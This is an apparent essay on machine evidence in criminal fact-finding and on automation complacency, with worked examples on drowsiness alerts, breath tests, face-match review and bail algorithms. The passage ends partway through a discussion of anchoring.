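# Automation complacency in criminal fact-finding: whether human checks can keep machine evidence just

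## Machine evidence and the people who are meant to check it

Machine evidence is information that a device or computer program generates and someone offers to prove a fact in a criminal case. Examples include a breath-alcohol reading, a face recognition match, and the statistic from a program that estimates whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. An email on a suspect's phone does not count, because the phone only stored what a person wrote. Some machine evidence replaces weaker proof. In *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Roth (2024) welcomes it as an alternative to eyewitness identifications, confessions and bite-mark comparisons, all of which have led to wrongful convictions, but warns that it can look more reliable than it is.

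The law usually responds to that danger by keeping a person in charge of the decision, in the hope that this detective, forensic examiner, judge or juror will catch the machine's errors. That hope fails when people show automation complacency, which means they check an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for.

In *Robot Testimony?*, Silverman, Arnold and Gless (2024) built their analysis on a kind of case they described as still hypothetical. A car monitors its driver for signs of tiredness, sounds an alert and logs it. The driver carries on, and some minutes later the car crosses the centre line and injures someone on a scooter. The prosecutor alleges negligence and offers the logged alert as proof that the driver was too tired to drive, or had at least been warned.

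The hypothetical case is based on a real crash. In 2015 a Swiss politician's Mercedes drifted across the road and hit a 17-year-old on a scooter, fracturing both her legs. According to The Local's *Swiss politician fined over crash that injured 17-year-old* (2016), the public prosecutor found him guilty of driving while incapacitated and of negligently causing bodily harm. The prosecutor attributed the drifting to fatigue from sleep apnea and concluded that the driver should have known he was tired, because the car's brake assist and lane-departure warning had come on several times during the journey. Neither function measures tiredness, so the prosecutor had to infer it from the car repeatedly leaving its lane. In the hypothetical case, the car's software makes that inference before the trial, and the people in the courtroom receive the conclusion.

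### Raw, processed and evaluative data

Silverman and colleagues sort machine-readable data into three kinds, which differ in practice by how far a person can retrace the result. Raw data is the first digital record of something physical, such as the rotation speed at each wheel, the time, a temperature, or whether a system was on or off. It may contain errors, but a person could in theory verify it, for instance with a stopwatch.

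Processed data, which the three authors call "measurement data", is what an algorithm calculates from raw data. For example, a car's speed is the average of the readings from four wheel sensors, and wheel slip is calculated from the differences between them. An expert with time and access to the algorithm can work back from the result to the readings. The authors concede that the line between raw and processed data is blurry, since even raw data needs some processing before anyone can read it.

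Evaluative data contains the machine's own assessment, such as "driver drowsy". A drowsiness detection system measures steering movements, sitting posture, breathing rate or eyelid movements and compares them with patterns from its training data. If the signs pass a threshold set by the programmer or the system itself, the system issues an alert and logs it. It does not record all the measurements behind the alert, and it normally stores nothing when there is no alert. An expert can therefore confirm from the log that an alert occurred but cannot redo the assessment. Trade secrets hide more of the process, and even specialists often cannot explain why a machine learning system gave a particular result.

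A drowsiness alert can be wrong for ordinary reasons. A system trained on drivers with round, open eyes may misjudge a rested driver whose eyelids naturally droop. A system may also misjudge someone who sits awkwardly after a hard workout. *When Machines Become Witnesses* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, gives the example of a driver who swerves to avoid an animal. The system registers only the sudden steering movement and may class it as microsleep. A log without alerts is also weak evidence that the driver was alert. Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, a page for owners, cautions that warnings may not come when a camera is dirty or damaged.

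Accounts differ on whether the systems allow for the individual driver. Silverman and colleagues believe the systems have no baseline for a specific person, whereas Transport Canada's *Driver monitoring* describes some that learn the driver's pattern in the first few minutes of each trip and look for changes from it. That should help someone who always steers loosely, but if a driver sets off tired, the system would presumably treat tired driving as the baseline.

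The European Union has required drowsiness warnings in newly approved models of cars and lorries since July 2022, according to ADAC, the German motoring association. ADAC also notes that the European Commission does not specify which signs the system should detect, and that manufacturers validate their own products. Alerts from two makes of car may therefore be based on different definitions of drowsiness. Courts that used these alerts as evidence would also be relying on a system built to make drivers take a break, whereas radar guns and breathalysers are built to produce evidence.

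It is less clear where the familiar forensic tools belong. In *AI in the Courtroom* (2020), Gless classes DNA kits and forensic face recognition as analytical tools, separate from devices that convey a message of their own. A drowsiness detector conveys such a message because it assesses the driver, whereas anti-lock brakes only respond to the road. Roth interprets "evaluative data" more broadly, as the output of sophisticated algorithms that nobody could reproduce by hand, and includes the output of DNA-mixture software. Her broader reading suits the problem of human checking better, because a juror cannot redo either a DNA-mixture calculation or a drowsiness assessment.

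### The human decision points of a case

A human decision point is a step that a case cannot pass until a named person has decided. A prosecution like the one in the example has seven, though legal systems arrange them differently and some cases skip a few.

The alert first serves as a lead. The investigator at the roadside has an injured rider and a damaged car, and the cause could be speed, drink, a phone, a mechanical fault or sleep. After learning of the alert, the investigator decides whether to pursue fatigue and how much effort to spend on the other explanations. The next decision is whether to seek a warrant or make an arrest. United States law requires probable cause, a level of suspicion well short of proof, for either step, and somebody has to judge whether the alert supplies it.

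The forensic examiner then reads out the data, decrypting it first if necessary, and documents the equipment, the software and every file so that a second expert could repeat the work. Silverman and colleagues would confine the examiner to two levels of question. At the source level, the examiner asks whether the car's storage device holds relevant data and what the values are. At the activity level, the examiner compares how well the findings fit two accounts, one in which the driver's drowsiness set off the alert and one in which something unrelated to the driver's fitness did. Swiss and German courts expect a sort of likelihood ratio here, a statement of how much better the findings fit one account than the other. Whether the driver was unfit to drive is an offence-level question for the court, and the examiner should not answer it.

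The prosecutor decides whether to charge the driver, and with what. The Swiss case ended at this stage because the politician accepted the prosecutor's summary penalty order. Such an order fixes a punishment and becomes enforceable unless the accused asks for a court hearing. The prosecutor therefore also acted as fact-finder, the person who decides what happened, which at a trial is the role of a judge or jury.

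If the case goes to trial, a judge decides whether to admit the alert as evidence. American courts apply the Daubert or the Frye test to expert evidence. Under Daubert, judges consider, among other things, whether a method has been tested and has a known error rate; under Frye, they consider whether scientists generally accept it. Roth pointed out in 2024 that both tests covered only human experts, so a prosecutor who offered machine output without an expert had to show little more than that it was authentic and relevant. German criminal procedure recognises four forms of evidence (experts, documents, inspection and testimony), and a court there would most probably call an expert to present the alert.

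Once the alert is admitted, the fact-finder must decide how much it proves. It might show that an average person giving off those signals would count as drowsy, that this driver was drowsy, or that this driver had notice of a problem and drove on. An alert that is poor proof of drowsiness may still be fair proof of notice. Silverman and colleagues hold that a court cannot simply adopt the system's evaluation, because the court must conclusively assess the evidence itself. They do not settle the grounds on which a judge could disregard that evaluation. Finally, the fact-finder must decide whether the driver was unfit and whether it was negligent to drive on.

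Each of these people depends on the choices of those who came before. If the investigator followed the alert and never had the brakes examined, the fact-finder will hear a good deal of evidence about fatigue but none about the brakes. Other evidence that seems to confirm the alert may have been found only because someone looked for it in response to the alert.

### Who does the checking, and why nobody can cross-examine the machine

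In adversarial systems such as that of the United States, the prosecution and defence each investigate, choose their witnesses and challenge the other side's evidence. In the inquisitorial systems of continental Europe, the authorities compile a case file, and a court-appointed expert can examine a device at length and give both sides the results. Gless finds that neither system is ready for evidence from consumer devices. Adversarial procedure offers many ways to challenge such evidence in the courtroom but few ways to introduce a record of lengthy testing done elsewhere. Inquisitorial procedure allows for that testing but gives the defence weak tools for contesting the results. Gless proposes combining the strengths of the two.

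Neither system can question the machine itself as a witness. Cross-examination works on a witness who can explain, add context or contradict an earlier statement, and a drowsiness-detection system can do none of this for a particular alert. Its programmer could testify in general terms, but, as Roth observes, the output came from the algorithm's operation rather than the programmer's own thinking. Software also runs in much the same way from one case to the next, so repeated testing and code inspection are more likely to expose its errors than questions at a single trial.

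Even when an expert finds errors in a machine's code, a court may still admit its results. A software expert who reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol machine used in several American states, documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he believed could affect the reading. Roth reports that the reviewing court declined to exclude the reading, partly because the expert could not say with "reasonable certainty" that the errors had produced a false result in that case. The court did require changes to the program for future use.

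Defendants can challenge machine evidence more easily when the output is a measurement. A driver who disputes a radar gun's result can obtain the whole set of frequency and speed values, as Silverman and colleagues explain, and a court could ask for a second dataset from a different method, such as a video of the scene that reveals a parked trailer distorting the signal. This second measurement is an independent check because its result does not depend on the first machine's output or on anything that output selected. Germany's Constitutional Court held in November 2020 that defendants in speeding cases have, in principle, a right to inspect all the data behind the charge, including raw data. The same right would help the driver in the drowsiness case much less, because the car never stored most of what its system measured.

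### Roth's argument for keeping a human in the loop

Roth sets out four principles for digital and machine evidence. Three concern safeguards in development and testing, the defence's access to the evidence and the technology, and its right to contest both. The fourth is that defendants should have a fact-finding process that is competent to assess the evidence but does not fully automate significant decisions about their liberty. Her argument for the fourth principle has five premises.

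1. **Mechanised proof leaves less room for equity and mercy.** Equity here means correcting a result that is legal but unjust, and mercy means leniency beyond what a defendant deserves. American criminal justice had already become more mechanical through mandatory arrest laws, sentencing guidelines and fixed blood-alcohol limits. Machine evidence accelerates the change.

2. **Humans must therefore keep the significant decisions.** They are to serve as human safety valves, people with the power to stop a wrong or unjust result, at charging, at the finding of guilt or at punishment. This does not extend to every question of fact. Roth accepts that jurors might lose the power to decide whether a traffic light was red, so long as they still decide whether the defendant drove recklessly. In the drowsiness case a machine record might settle whether the alert sounded, while negligence would remain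 a human judgement.

3. **A human who defers blindly protects nothing.** If judges merely rubber-stamp the scores of risk assessment tools at sentencing, there is little reason to keep judges in the process. Juries, too, might defer irrationally to the apparent objectivity of a machine.

4. **Good design can counter deference.** Roth recommends jury instructions that explain how a machine's output can mislead, much as a jury looking at a photograph should hear about the lens and the angle. She also points to human factors engineering, the study of how people and technical systems work together, as a source of better methods.

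5. **Some uses conflict with human-delivered justice however well people check them.** Human-delivered justice is the ideal that those who judge guilt and punishment should be people who can show mercy and answer for the outcome. Roth's examples of machines that a society might reject as dehumanising are deception detectors and the penile plethysmograph, which measures sexual arousal. A jurisdiction might also give up systems too complex to explain, even if they promised more accurate verdicts. She wants a formal procedure through which stakeholders can challenge such uses, and she wants jurisdictions to settle these questions before they go looking for technology.

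## What the human is kept for

Lawmakers who ask for a "human in the loop" usually worry that the machine will be wrong. Roth's safety valves also guard against a result that is legally correct but unjust. Other writers want a person there whatever the result, because they think anyone accused of a crime has a right to answer to a human being and to get answers back. "Human in the loop" covers all three jobs, and someone who does one well may not be able to do another.

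### Two breath tests

Suppose it is an offence to drive with a blood-alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or more, and police stop two women on the same night. Anna has had one glass of wine, but the breath-test device reads 0.11 because a technician calibrated it badly. Maria's reading of 0.11 is correct. She had planned to sleep at a friend's house, but a man there attacked her and she drove away to escape him.

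Anna needs someone to catch the machine's error. Such errors are fairly common. Reason's *This Chronicle of Sloppy Alcohol Breath Testing Highlights the Hidden Problems* recounts a New York Times investigation which found that judges in Massachusetts and New Jersey threw out more than 30,000 breath tests within twelve months, largely because of human mistakes and lax oversight. Someone who sympathizes with Anna still can't find the fault without maintenance records, a second sample or access to the device, and may not get them. *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test* (2019) reports that New Jersey bought its Alcotest under a contract that forbids the state to reverse-engineer the machine.

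Maria needs someone who can spare her some or all of the punishment, because a recheck would only confirm the number. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity for people who break the law to avoid a greater harm, and a court may be able to acquit her on that ground. But the defence may fail if she drove on for twenty minutes after she was safe, or could have phoned for help. She would then depend on a prosecutor who declines to charge her, a jury that refuses to convict, or a judge who passes a light sentence.

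Both women may also want someone to answer to them. If the manufacturer found the calibration fault and a computer cancelled Anna's charge, the error would be corrected, but nobody would have listened to her or accounted for what happened. A program with an exception for emergencies might clear Maria without anyone hearing about the attack.

A more accurate device helps only Anna. If engineers eliminated every false reading, she would drive home, but Maria would still face the same charge on the same reading. Accuracy could even leave Maria worse off. As long as breath tests are fallible, a juror who finds her conviction harsh can focus on doubts about the reading and acquit. A flawless device would remove those doubts, so leniency would have to come from someone with open authority to grant it. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, explores the extreme case through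 a fictional "Watcher". It questions whether even perfect surveillance would improve the law and considers ways to preserve human mercy in an automated system.

The three jobs require different people and powers. An auditor who never meets Anna may be the best person to find the calibration fault. A prosecutor can drop Maria's case without ever doubting a machine. A judge may hear Anna patiently, explain the verdict and take responsibility for it, and still convict her on a false reading. A rule that only requires a person in the process doesn't specify what that person must know and be free to do.

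### How proof, blame and punishment became mechanical

Maria's difficulty begins with the offence itself, which is defined by a number. *Trial by Machine* (Roth, 2016) describes a similar shift across American criminal justice. Gadgets and interpretive software take over from human witnesses, and mechanical proxies from jurors' judgements of moral blame. Sentencing guidelines and actuarial instruments, which score offenders statistically, replace judges' own assessments of the right punishment.

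A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what the law is meant to address. An offence of driving while impaired requires a fact-finder to evaluate the driving and the driver, whereas a "per se" law makes the alcohol level itself the crime, whether or not the driver was impaired. Once a number defines the offence, a device can prove it, and once devices can prove numbers cheaply, legislators have a reason to write offences as numbers. Roth (2015), in *The Uneasy Case for Marijuana as Chemical Impairment*, found that states borrowed the per se model from drunk driving when they began to legalise marijuana, because laws against driving with any trace of an illegal drug no longer fitted. *Trial by Machine* criticises proxies for blame as oversimplified and often dramatically inaccurate.

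Mandatory rules have a similar effect at the other stages. Suppose the law obliges the officer to arrest everyone over the limit, the prosecutor's office charges every such case, and a guideline fixes the sentence. Each rule looks tolerable as long as someone later in the case can correct it, but together they leave Maria with nobody who has the power to help her. For this reason, Roth argues in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that discretion matters more as rules become stricter, because more depends on each official who still has a choice.

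Roth's *Trial by Machine* also objects to the state avoiding machines in some areas. The state promotes DNA software as objective, and that software typically produces statistics more damaging to the defendant. Yet the state praises the subjective judgement of fingerprint and toolmark analysts, whose sweeping claims of identity might be weaker if software did the comparison. In *Automatic – for the People?* (2016), a review for the online journal Jotwell, Zarsky finds this the article's most convincing point. Prosecutors welcome machines that reduce false negatives (guilty people who go free) but resist the same machines when the defence wants to use them against false positives (innocent people who are convicted).

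Zarsky defends complaining both that machines are flawed and that defendants get too few of them. The two complaints are in some tension, which Zarsky compares to Woody Allen's joke about a restaurant with terrible food and such small portions. But machines are going to stay in the courts, so it makes sense to repair their flaws and also to share their advantages.

Roth calls a system in which people and machines work together "trial by cyborg". It relies on human judgement to guard against hidden errors and crude proxies, and uses machines where they could correct human bias, including where the state has had little political incentive to use them. Anna would presumably benefit from a second machine as much as from a sceptical juror, but Maria would need a person who is free to depart from the rule.

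### Red lights and reckless driving

If people and machines share fact-finding, someone must decide which questions a machine may settle. Roth uses a traffic-light example to draw the line between historical facts and evaluative ones such as recklessness. One reason to take historical questions away from jurors, according to *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, is that they may lack the "epistemic competence" to judge how much the evidence proves. The paper would preserve jury nullification, the power to acquit someone whom the evidence shows to be guilty. Roth notes that red-light cameras are the closest the United States has come to automated liability, and they lead only to a ticket in the mail, with no criminal record.

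Leaving facts to the machine and judgment to the jury works well when a device records a sharply defined event. Jurors who were not there have little to add to a working camera's record of a traffic light. They can, however, apply a standard of conduct to decide whether it was reckless to cross on red at that speed.

Machine output becomes a problem when it is worded as a historical fact but contains an evaluation. "The alert sounded at 23:14" describes an event, but "The driver was drowsy at 23:14" also depends on somebody's decision about how much drowsiness counts, because drowsiness is a vague concept. Gless (2023), in *Could robot judges believe?*, points out that a detection system might issue its warning at 80 per cent certainty. A court that accepted the system's output on drowsiness as historical fact would also be handing over the choice of threshold.

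Legislators can also replace an evaluative question with a historical one. Under a per se law, jurors decide whether Maria's blood-alcohol level reached 0.08 per cent, which is historical, instead of whether she was fit to drive, which is evaluative. Even if jurors keep every evaluative question in the case, there may be none left to decide. Roth's distinction therefore protects human judgement only where the definition of the offence still requires it.

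Historical facts matter to mercy too. If a dashboard camera proves that Maria ran a red light, whether she was reckless still depends partly on whether her attacker was following her. That is also a question of historical fact, but no device recorded the answer, so somebody has to decide whether to believe her. If a court limited the jury to evaluation and took its facts only from machines, it would lose the circumstances that make Maria's case different from any other case with a reading of 0.11. The safer version of Roth's rule would let a reliable record settle the event it captured and leave jurors free to find the surrounding facts.

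### Judgement by someone who could stand in the dock

The arguments so far defend human decision-makers for what they can do about a wrong or harsh result. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, which Pasquale reviewed for Jotwell in *Empathy, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue instead that in a liberal democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. A juror can see the law as constraints that citizens impose on themselves, and the defendant as the citizen who happens to face them today. The defendant can see that she might have been the juror. A robot judge breaks this symmetry because nobody can put it on trial or send it to prison.

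Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility has value even if human judges are no more accurate than machines. They argue that it makes judges take the gravity of a decision seriously and makes a trial a democratic act, especially when jurors respond as fellow humans rather than as officials. Pasquale adds that litigants should be able to plead their case to someone who can viscerally grasp the boredom and violence of a prison stay. He does not think it is enough for people to gather data for a machine that decides. Zarsky reports a similar claim from Europe, where many hold that letting a machine decide an important matter about a person insults that person's dignity.

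The roles may not be very reversible in practice. A well-paid judge is in theory subject to the same drink-driving law as a homeless defendant, but the two are unlikely ever to change places. Juries fit the theory better. However, the requirement concerns only who decides, not how they do it. If twelve jurors accept a breath-test result without thinking about it, the trial still meets the requirement because they could all be prosecuted themselves, even though the machine's result in effect determines the verdict.

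Gless asks whether a robot could "believe" that a defendant is guilty. Her article responds to the legal scholar Sarah Summers, who holds that a judge "legally believes" a fact when she trusts the result of a process that complied with all the procedural rules. A robot seems likely to meet that definition, because programmers can make it follow every rule. Gless considers the objection that belief requires a mind and that a calculated probability is something else, but she does not rely on it. She thinks that if courts came to value probabilities above a vaguely defined human conviction, they might well accept that robots can believe in the legal sense.

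Gless's decisive objection is that robots cannot explain themselves. The European Court of Human Rights expects courts to give reasons, so that the accused and the public can understand the verdict and judge whether the court's use of authority was justified. In the drowsiness case, no one can reconstruct the events before the crash, and Gless observes that the judge must either believe what the robot "believed" or discard the evidence. Neither choice gives the driver a reason he could contest.

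Better technology would weaken only one of the two objections. A machine that could give meaningful reasons, and let people confront them, would remove much of the obstacle that Gless describes. It would not satisfy Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, because it still could not be put on trial itself. Humans do not always meet the demand for reasons either. Common-law juries convict without explaining themselves, and Woods, in *Robophobia*, notes that American judges regularly issue orders without an explanation and may rationalise afterwards when they do give one. In place of reasons, a jury offers an open hearing and citizens who take responsibility. Both are part of the third job, and accuracy does not provide them.

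### Convicting on bare statistics

Since the 1970s, American scholars have also questioned the legitimacy of verdicts that rest on "naked statistical evidence" alone, according to *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*. They worry that such a verdict treats the defendant as a member of a group and not as a person. In a hypothetical case, a hundred people drive home from a festival. Bar receipts prove that 95 of them were over the limit, but nobody can tell which. If police charge one driver at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that she is guilty. Most people would still refuse to convict her, because the evidence would be the same if she had drunk only water.

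A breath test can give the same probability of guilt as bare statistics without sharing their defect. Suppose that 95 per cent of a device's readings over the limit are correct. The device may be wrong about a particular driver, but its reading came from her breath and would probably have been different if she had not been drinking. The objection to bare statistics therefore does not apply to all machine evidence. It is much stronger against a score that estimates a defendant's dangerousness from how other people with similar records behaved. A drowsiness alert falls between the two, since it depends both on this driver's movements and on data from other drivers.

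Even if the festival figure rose to 99 guilty drivers out of a hundred, convicting the hundredth would be no fairer. Gless warns, however, that robots will make it more pressing to explain why a well-founded statistical assessment should be worth less than a human being's more or less well-defined belief. An answer has to rest on something other than the size of the number, such as its connection with what this defendant did.

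### Techniques to refuse outright

Some techniques might be unacceptable even with a careful person in charge and a low error rate. In *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Roth compares such techniques, including deception detection, to forcibly pumping a suspect's stomach, which may find real drugs but violates due process. In *Artificial Justice*, a panel discussion published by Grimm, Grossman and colleagues (2021), the legal scholar Hildebrandt argues that lawyers should ask whether they want to use a system at all, which she calls "question zero", before they ask how to improve or assess it.

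The reason for refusing a technique determines how long the refusal will last. A court that excludes lie detectors because they are unreliable should admit them once they become reliable. Gless bases the refusal on dignity, which she ties to explanation. On her account, judging people by a machine that measures their breathing, heart rate or pupils and gives no reasons treats them as objects, so a lie detector that could explain its result might be less objectionable. Roth would have a jurisdiction reject a method of determining guilt if the public regards it as inhumane. That gives the public a say, but it also makes the prohibition depend on opinions about machines, which may rest on prejudice.

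A ban can also hurt defendants. Roth notes that the state attacks the polygraph as unreliable at trial, where typically only defendants offer the results, but routinely uses it in probation revocation hearings. If courts refuse the evidence to protect the dignity of the accused, it is hard to see why a defendant who has passed a test cannot waive that protection. A court could reply that jurors would then hold it against every defendant who did not take one. Either position is defensible, but a rule does not protect dignity if it stops the defence from using the polygraph at trial and lets the state use it elsewhere.

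### Would a machine decide better?

All these arguments assume that human discretion is worth keeping. The most impressive figures against that assumption come from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* compares a machine-learning model's bail decisions with those of judges, who must predict what a defendant will do if released. In one simulation, the model cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and it was possible to achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

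The comparison was difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average, so the behavior of the extra people lenient judges release gives some evidence of how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers also had to consider that judges may have aims beyond the outcome the model predicts, such as preventing violent crime in particular or avoiding racial inequity.

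The figures are the upper end of what a simulation found, and the simulation let the model's predictions determine who went to jail. It takes field studies to show what happens when judges receive a prediction and can ignore it. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a United States government digest of the research, the model predicted failure to appear in court, and for simplicity the researchers left out whether to set bail and how much. The gains are also specific to this model and do not apply to risk scores in general. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which 400 online participants read short descriptions of real defendants and guessed who would reoffend. They were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool.

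The study's lesson applies only partly to verdicts. A bail decision depends on a forecast, which can later be checked for the defendants the court releases, whereas a verdict concerns a past event, and often nothing happens afterward that would reveal a mistake. A better forecast also can't establish whether Maria deserves a conviction. The study is still a serious challenge to the idea of keeping a human to catch errors. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the person supervising it, each intervention is likely to make things worse unless that person has information or a method that the machine lacks.

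The promise of fairer results also depends on what people mean by fair. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* recounts the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than white ones to have received a "dangerous" label. The manufacturer answered that Black and white defendants with the same score presented the same risk. Both can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates, as an invented example shows:

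| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Labelled high-risk but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |

A high-risk label is correct 60 per cent of the time in both groups. But it is given to 200 of the 500 people in Group A who stay out of trouble (40 per cent), and to only 80 of the 800 in Group B (10 per cent). Hildebrandt notes that designers can instruct a system to equalise these false-alarm rates, but that doing so causes other errors. Somebody has to choose which inequality to accept. Automation moves that choice from the courtroom to the design stage, where people can debate it openly but no individual defendant gets a hearing.

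### Prejudice against machines

Woods argues that the demand for human decision-makers is often itself a bias, which he calls robophobia. Patients prefer human doctors even after learning that a computer is more effective. Experimental subjects who see an algorithm make one mistake lose nearly all faith in it, though they forgive people for similar mistakes. In a survey, judges held self-driving cars more responsible than human-driven cars for identical conduct, and awarded the injured party more money. Woods thinks any machine should be judged against the alternative. Bail algorithms can err and discriminate, but so do the judges they would replace, and he cites evidence that the algorithms are at least as good.

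Woods therefore concludes that people should accept much more risk from algorithms than they do now. They should sometimes even accept a machine that performs worse than a human, if it is likely to overtake the human soon. He suggests that courts might use bail algorithms unless someone makes a compelling due-process argument against them. He would sometimes remove the human from the loop, because he finds considerable evidence that human intervention can cancel the advantages of automation. He also rejects the idea that a preference for human judgement is a private matter, because a litigant who insists on a slower and less fair procedure burdens everyone else.

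Roth and Woods agree on part of this. Roth would also compare machines with existing human practice, and gives the example of court reporters who mistranscribe African American Vernacular English in ways that affect a case. Software that made fewer such mistakes would reduce bias even if it made some. Woods concedes that an algorithm can spread its harms unfairly, that a single bad one can do enormous damage across millions of decisions, and that its makers have commercial reasons to encourage dependence. He also accepts that people sometimes trust machines too much. Distrust and over-reliance can coexist, so evidence that patients avoid computerised diagnosis does not establish that jurors will be sceptical of a breath test.

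The main disagreement is over whether a human is needed to answer to the accused. Woods treats Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's theory as an attempt to rationalise an intuition, and observes that they would keep humans involved even if accuracy and consistency suffered. They would agree that this is their position, since they claim that judgement by an equal has value apart from its results. Woods explicitly rejects any right to have a human perform a task. His examples of road deaths and missed diagnoses show that such a right can lead to worse outcomes, but they don't refute it, because in those settings hardly anyone wants more than a good outcome. Anyone who insists on a human decision in criminal cases should be prepared to say how many additional errors they would accept, and neither side gives a figure.

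### Mercy for whom?

The objection most relevant to Maria is Zarsky's suspicion that leniency is often another privilege of elites, and that automation meets resistance partly because it would take this advantage from them. If Maria is articulate, well dressed and able to afford a good lawyer, a prosecutor may believe her account of the attack. A poorer woman with a police record might tell the same story and go to prison. A fixed rule would at least treat them alike. Zarsky adds that it can be fairer to live with a central authority's systematic errors than with the biases of many officials who each apply the rules in their own way.

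Abolishing leniency would achieve equality by convicting both women, which helps neither. It would also leave police free to choose whom to stop. But the objection has force against a system that removes discretion from judges and juries while letting prosecutors drop cases in private. Such a system still allows leniency, but outsiders have little chance to see who benefits from it.

Roth's distinction between equity and mercy partly solves this problem. Maria's strongest claim is one of equity. Her reason, that she was escaping an attacker, is one any other driver in her position could give. An official who accepts or rejects it can write it down, and a reviewer can compare it with other cases. Mercy in Roth's strict sense goes beyond what a person deserves. Roth grants that it may be irrational but values it as a sign of compassion and shared humanity. Because mercy can't be measured against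 what people deserve, unequal mercy is much harder to detect or correct. Written reasons would not guarantee the same treatment for two women with the same story, but they would give the one sent to prison something to appeal against.

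## What automation complacency is and how it arises

Automation complacency means looking too little at information beyond a machine's output, given the machine's error rate and the stakes. A person has to look beyond the output to correct a machine's error, spare someone an unjust result or explain a verdict. Complacency describes how the person works, so it can be present even when the machine makes no mistakes. A detective who approves fifty face matches without opening the images has been complacent each time, even if every match is correct.

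The errors that result are called automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, divides them into errors of omission and commission. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose a thief's photograph is in a police database but the face recognition software does not return it. A detective who concludes that the thief is not in the database makes an omission error. If the software returns the wrong man and she arrests him despite a visible difference between the faces, she makes a commission error.

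Other writers use "automation bias" to mean the tendency rather than the errors. The European Union's AI Act describes it as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider this definition legally expedient but scientifically simplified. It also groups automatic reliance with over-reliance, although a person may have good reason to trust an accurate machine without checking it every time.

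Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, express the tendency as a probability. In their model, a judge sees a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant, and J is the probability that she follows the recommendation in a case she would have decided differently on her own. If she and the tool would independently agree in 90 cases out of 100, a J of 0.5 raises agreement to 95, and a J of 1 raises it to 100. But J rises just as much when she gives up a correct view as when she gives up a mistaken one, so calling her complacent also requires a standard for how much checking is enough.

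### A thousand face matches

In an invented example, face recognition software sends a police unit 1,000 matches, of which 20 are false. Among the files they examine, reviewers catch 80 per cent of the false matches and wrongly reject 1 per cent of the true ones. One reviewer examines every file, while another examines 30 per cent and approves the rest unread.

| | Examines every file | Examines 30% of files |
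|---|---|---|
| False matches the reviewer catches | 16 | about 5 |
| False matches that pass | 4 | about 15 |
| True matches the reviewer wrongly rejects | about 10 | about 3 |
| Agreement with the machine | 97.4% | 99.2% |

A supervisor who sees only the agreement rates will find the two reviewers less than two percentage points apart. An agreement rate of 99.2 per cent is not proof that anything is wrong, because a reviewer who examined every file would have agreed with the software 99 per cent of the time if it had made no false matches. The total number of mistakes also reveals little, since the thorough reviewer makes about 14 and the other about 18. But the second reviewer's mistakes fall more often on people whom the software wrongly identified, because he or she fails to catch almost four times as many of those cases.

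The same numbers help to distinguish complacency from justified reliance. Examining every file stops 16 false matches but also rejects ten true ones. That is worthwhile if the next step is an arrest, since detectives may recover a lost lead by other means, but nobody can undo an innocent person's night in a cell. Now suppose that only one match in 1,000 is false. The same reviewer would stop 0.8 false matches on average and still reject about ten true ones, or twelve or thirteen for each false match she stopped. A unit could then reasonably examine only the files that might lead to an arrest, or look for a more accurate reviewer. Approving most files unread might be sensible at this lower error rate, although it would be complacent at the earlier one. A unit can't tell which situation it is in without knowing how often the software errs on the kind of images the unit gives it.

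### Eight explanations of one false match

Suppose one of the false matches identifies Daniel as the man who robbed a pharmacy. The footage shows a tattoo on the robber's neck, and Daniel has none. His employer's records also show that he was at work across the city at the time. The detective approves the match and applies for a warrant. Her decision was wrong, but several failures could have caused it, and she may not even have been at fault.

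| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Automation complacency | Did she check less than the software's error rate and a possible arrest called for? The answer would be the same if Daniel had been guilty. |
| Commission error | Would she have rejected Daniel, on the same images and records, if the software had not named him? |
| Omission error | The software failed to return the real robber's photograph. Would she have found him if she had not been relying on it? |
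| Justified reliance | Would a careful detective who knew the error rate and the stakes have stopped checking at the same point? |
| Anchoring | Would any first suggestion, even an arbitrary one, have pulled her judgement towards it? |
| Confirmation bias | Once she believed in Daniel's guilt, did she look for evidence against him and explain away the rest, as she would have if a witness had named him? |
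| Plain negligence | Would she have skipped the same checks in a case without software? |
| Selective adherence | Would she have rejected an equally strong match to someone she did not already suspect? |

More than one answer can be yes, because a complacent detective may go on to show confirmation bias. Complacency concerns how much she searches, while confirmation bias concerns which evidence she looks for. She may spend ten seconds checking the match and then a week looking only for evidence that Daniel did it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes confirmation bias and automation bias as related constructs.

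Anchoring is easier to measure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, explain the usual formula, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

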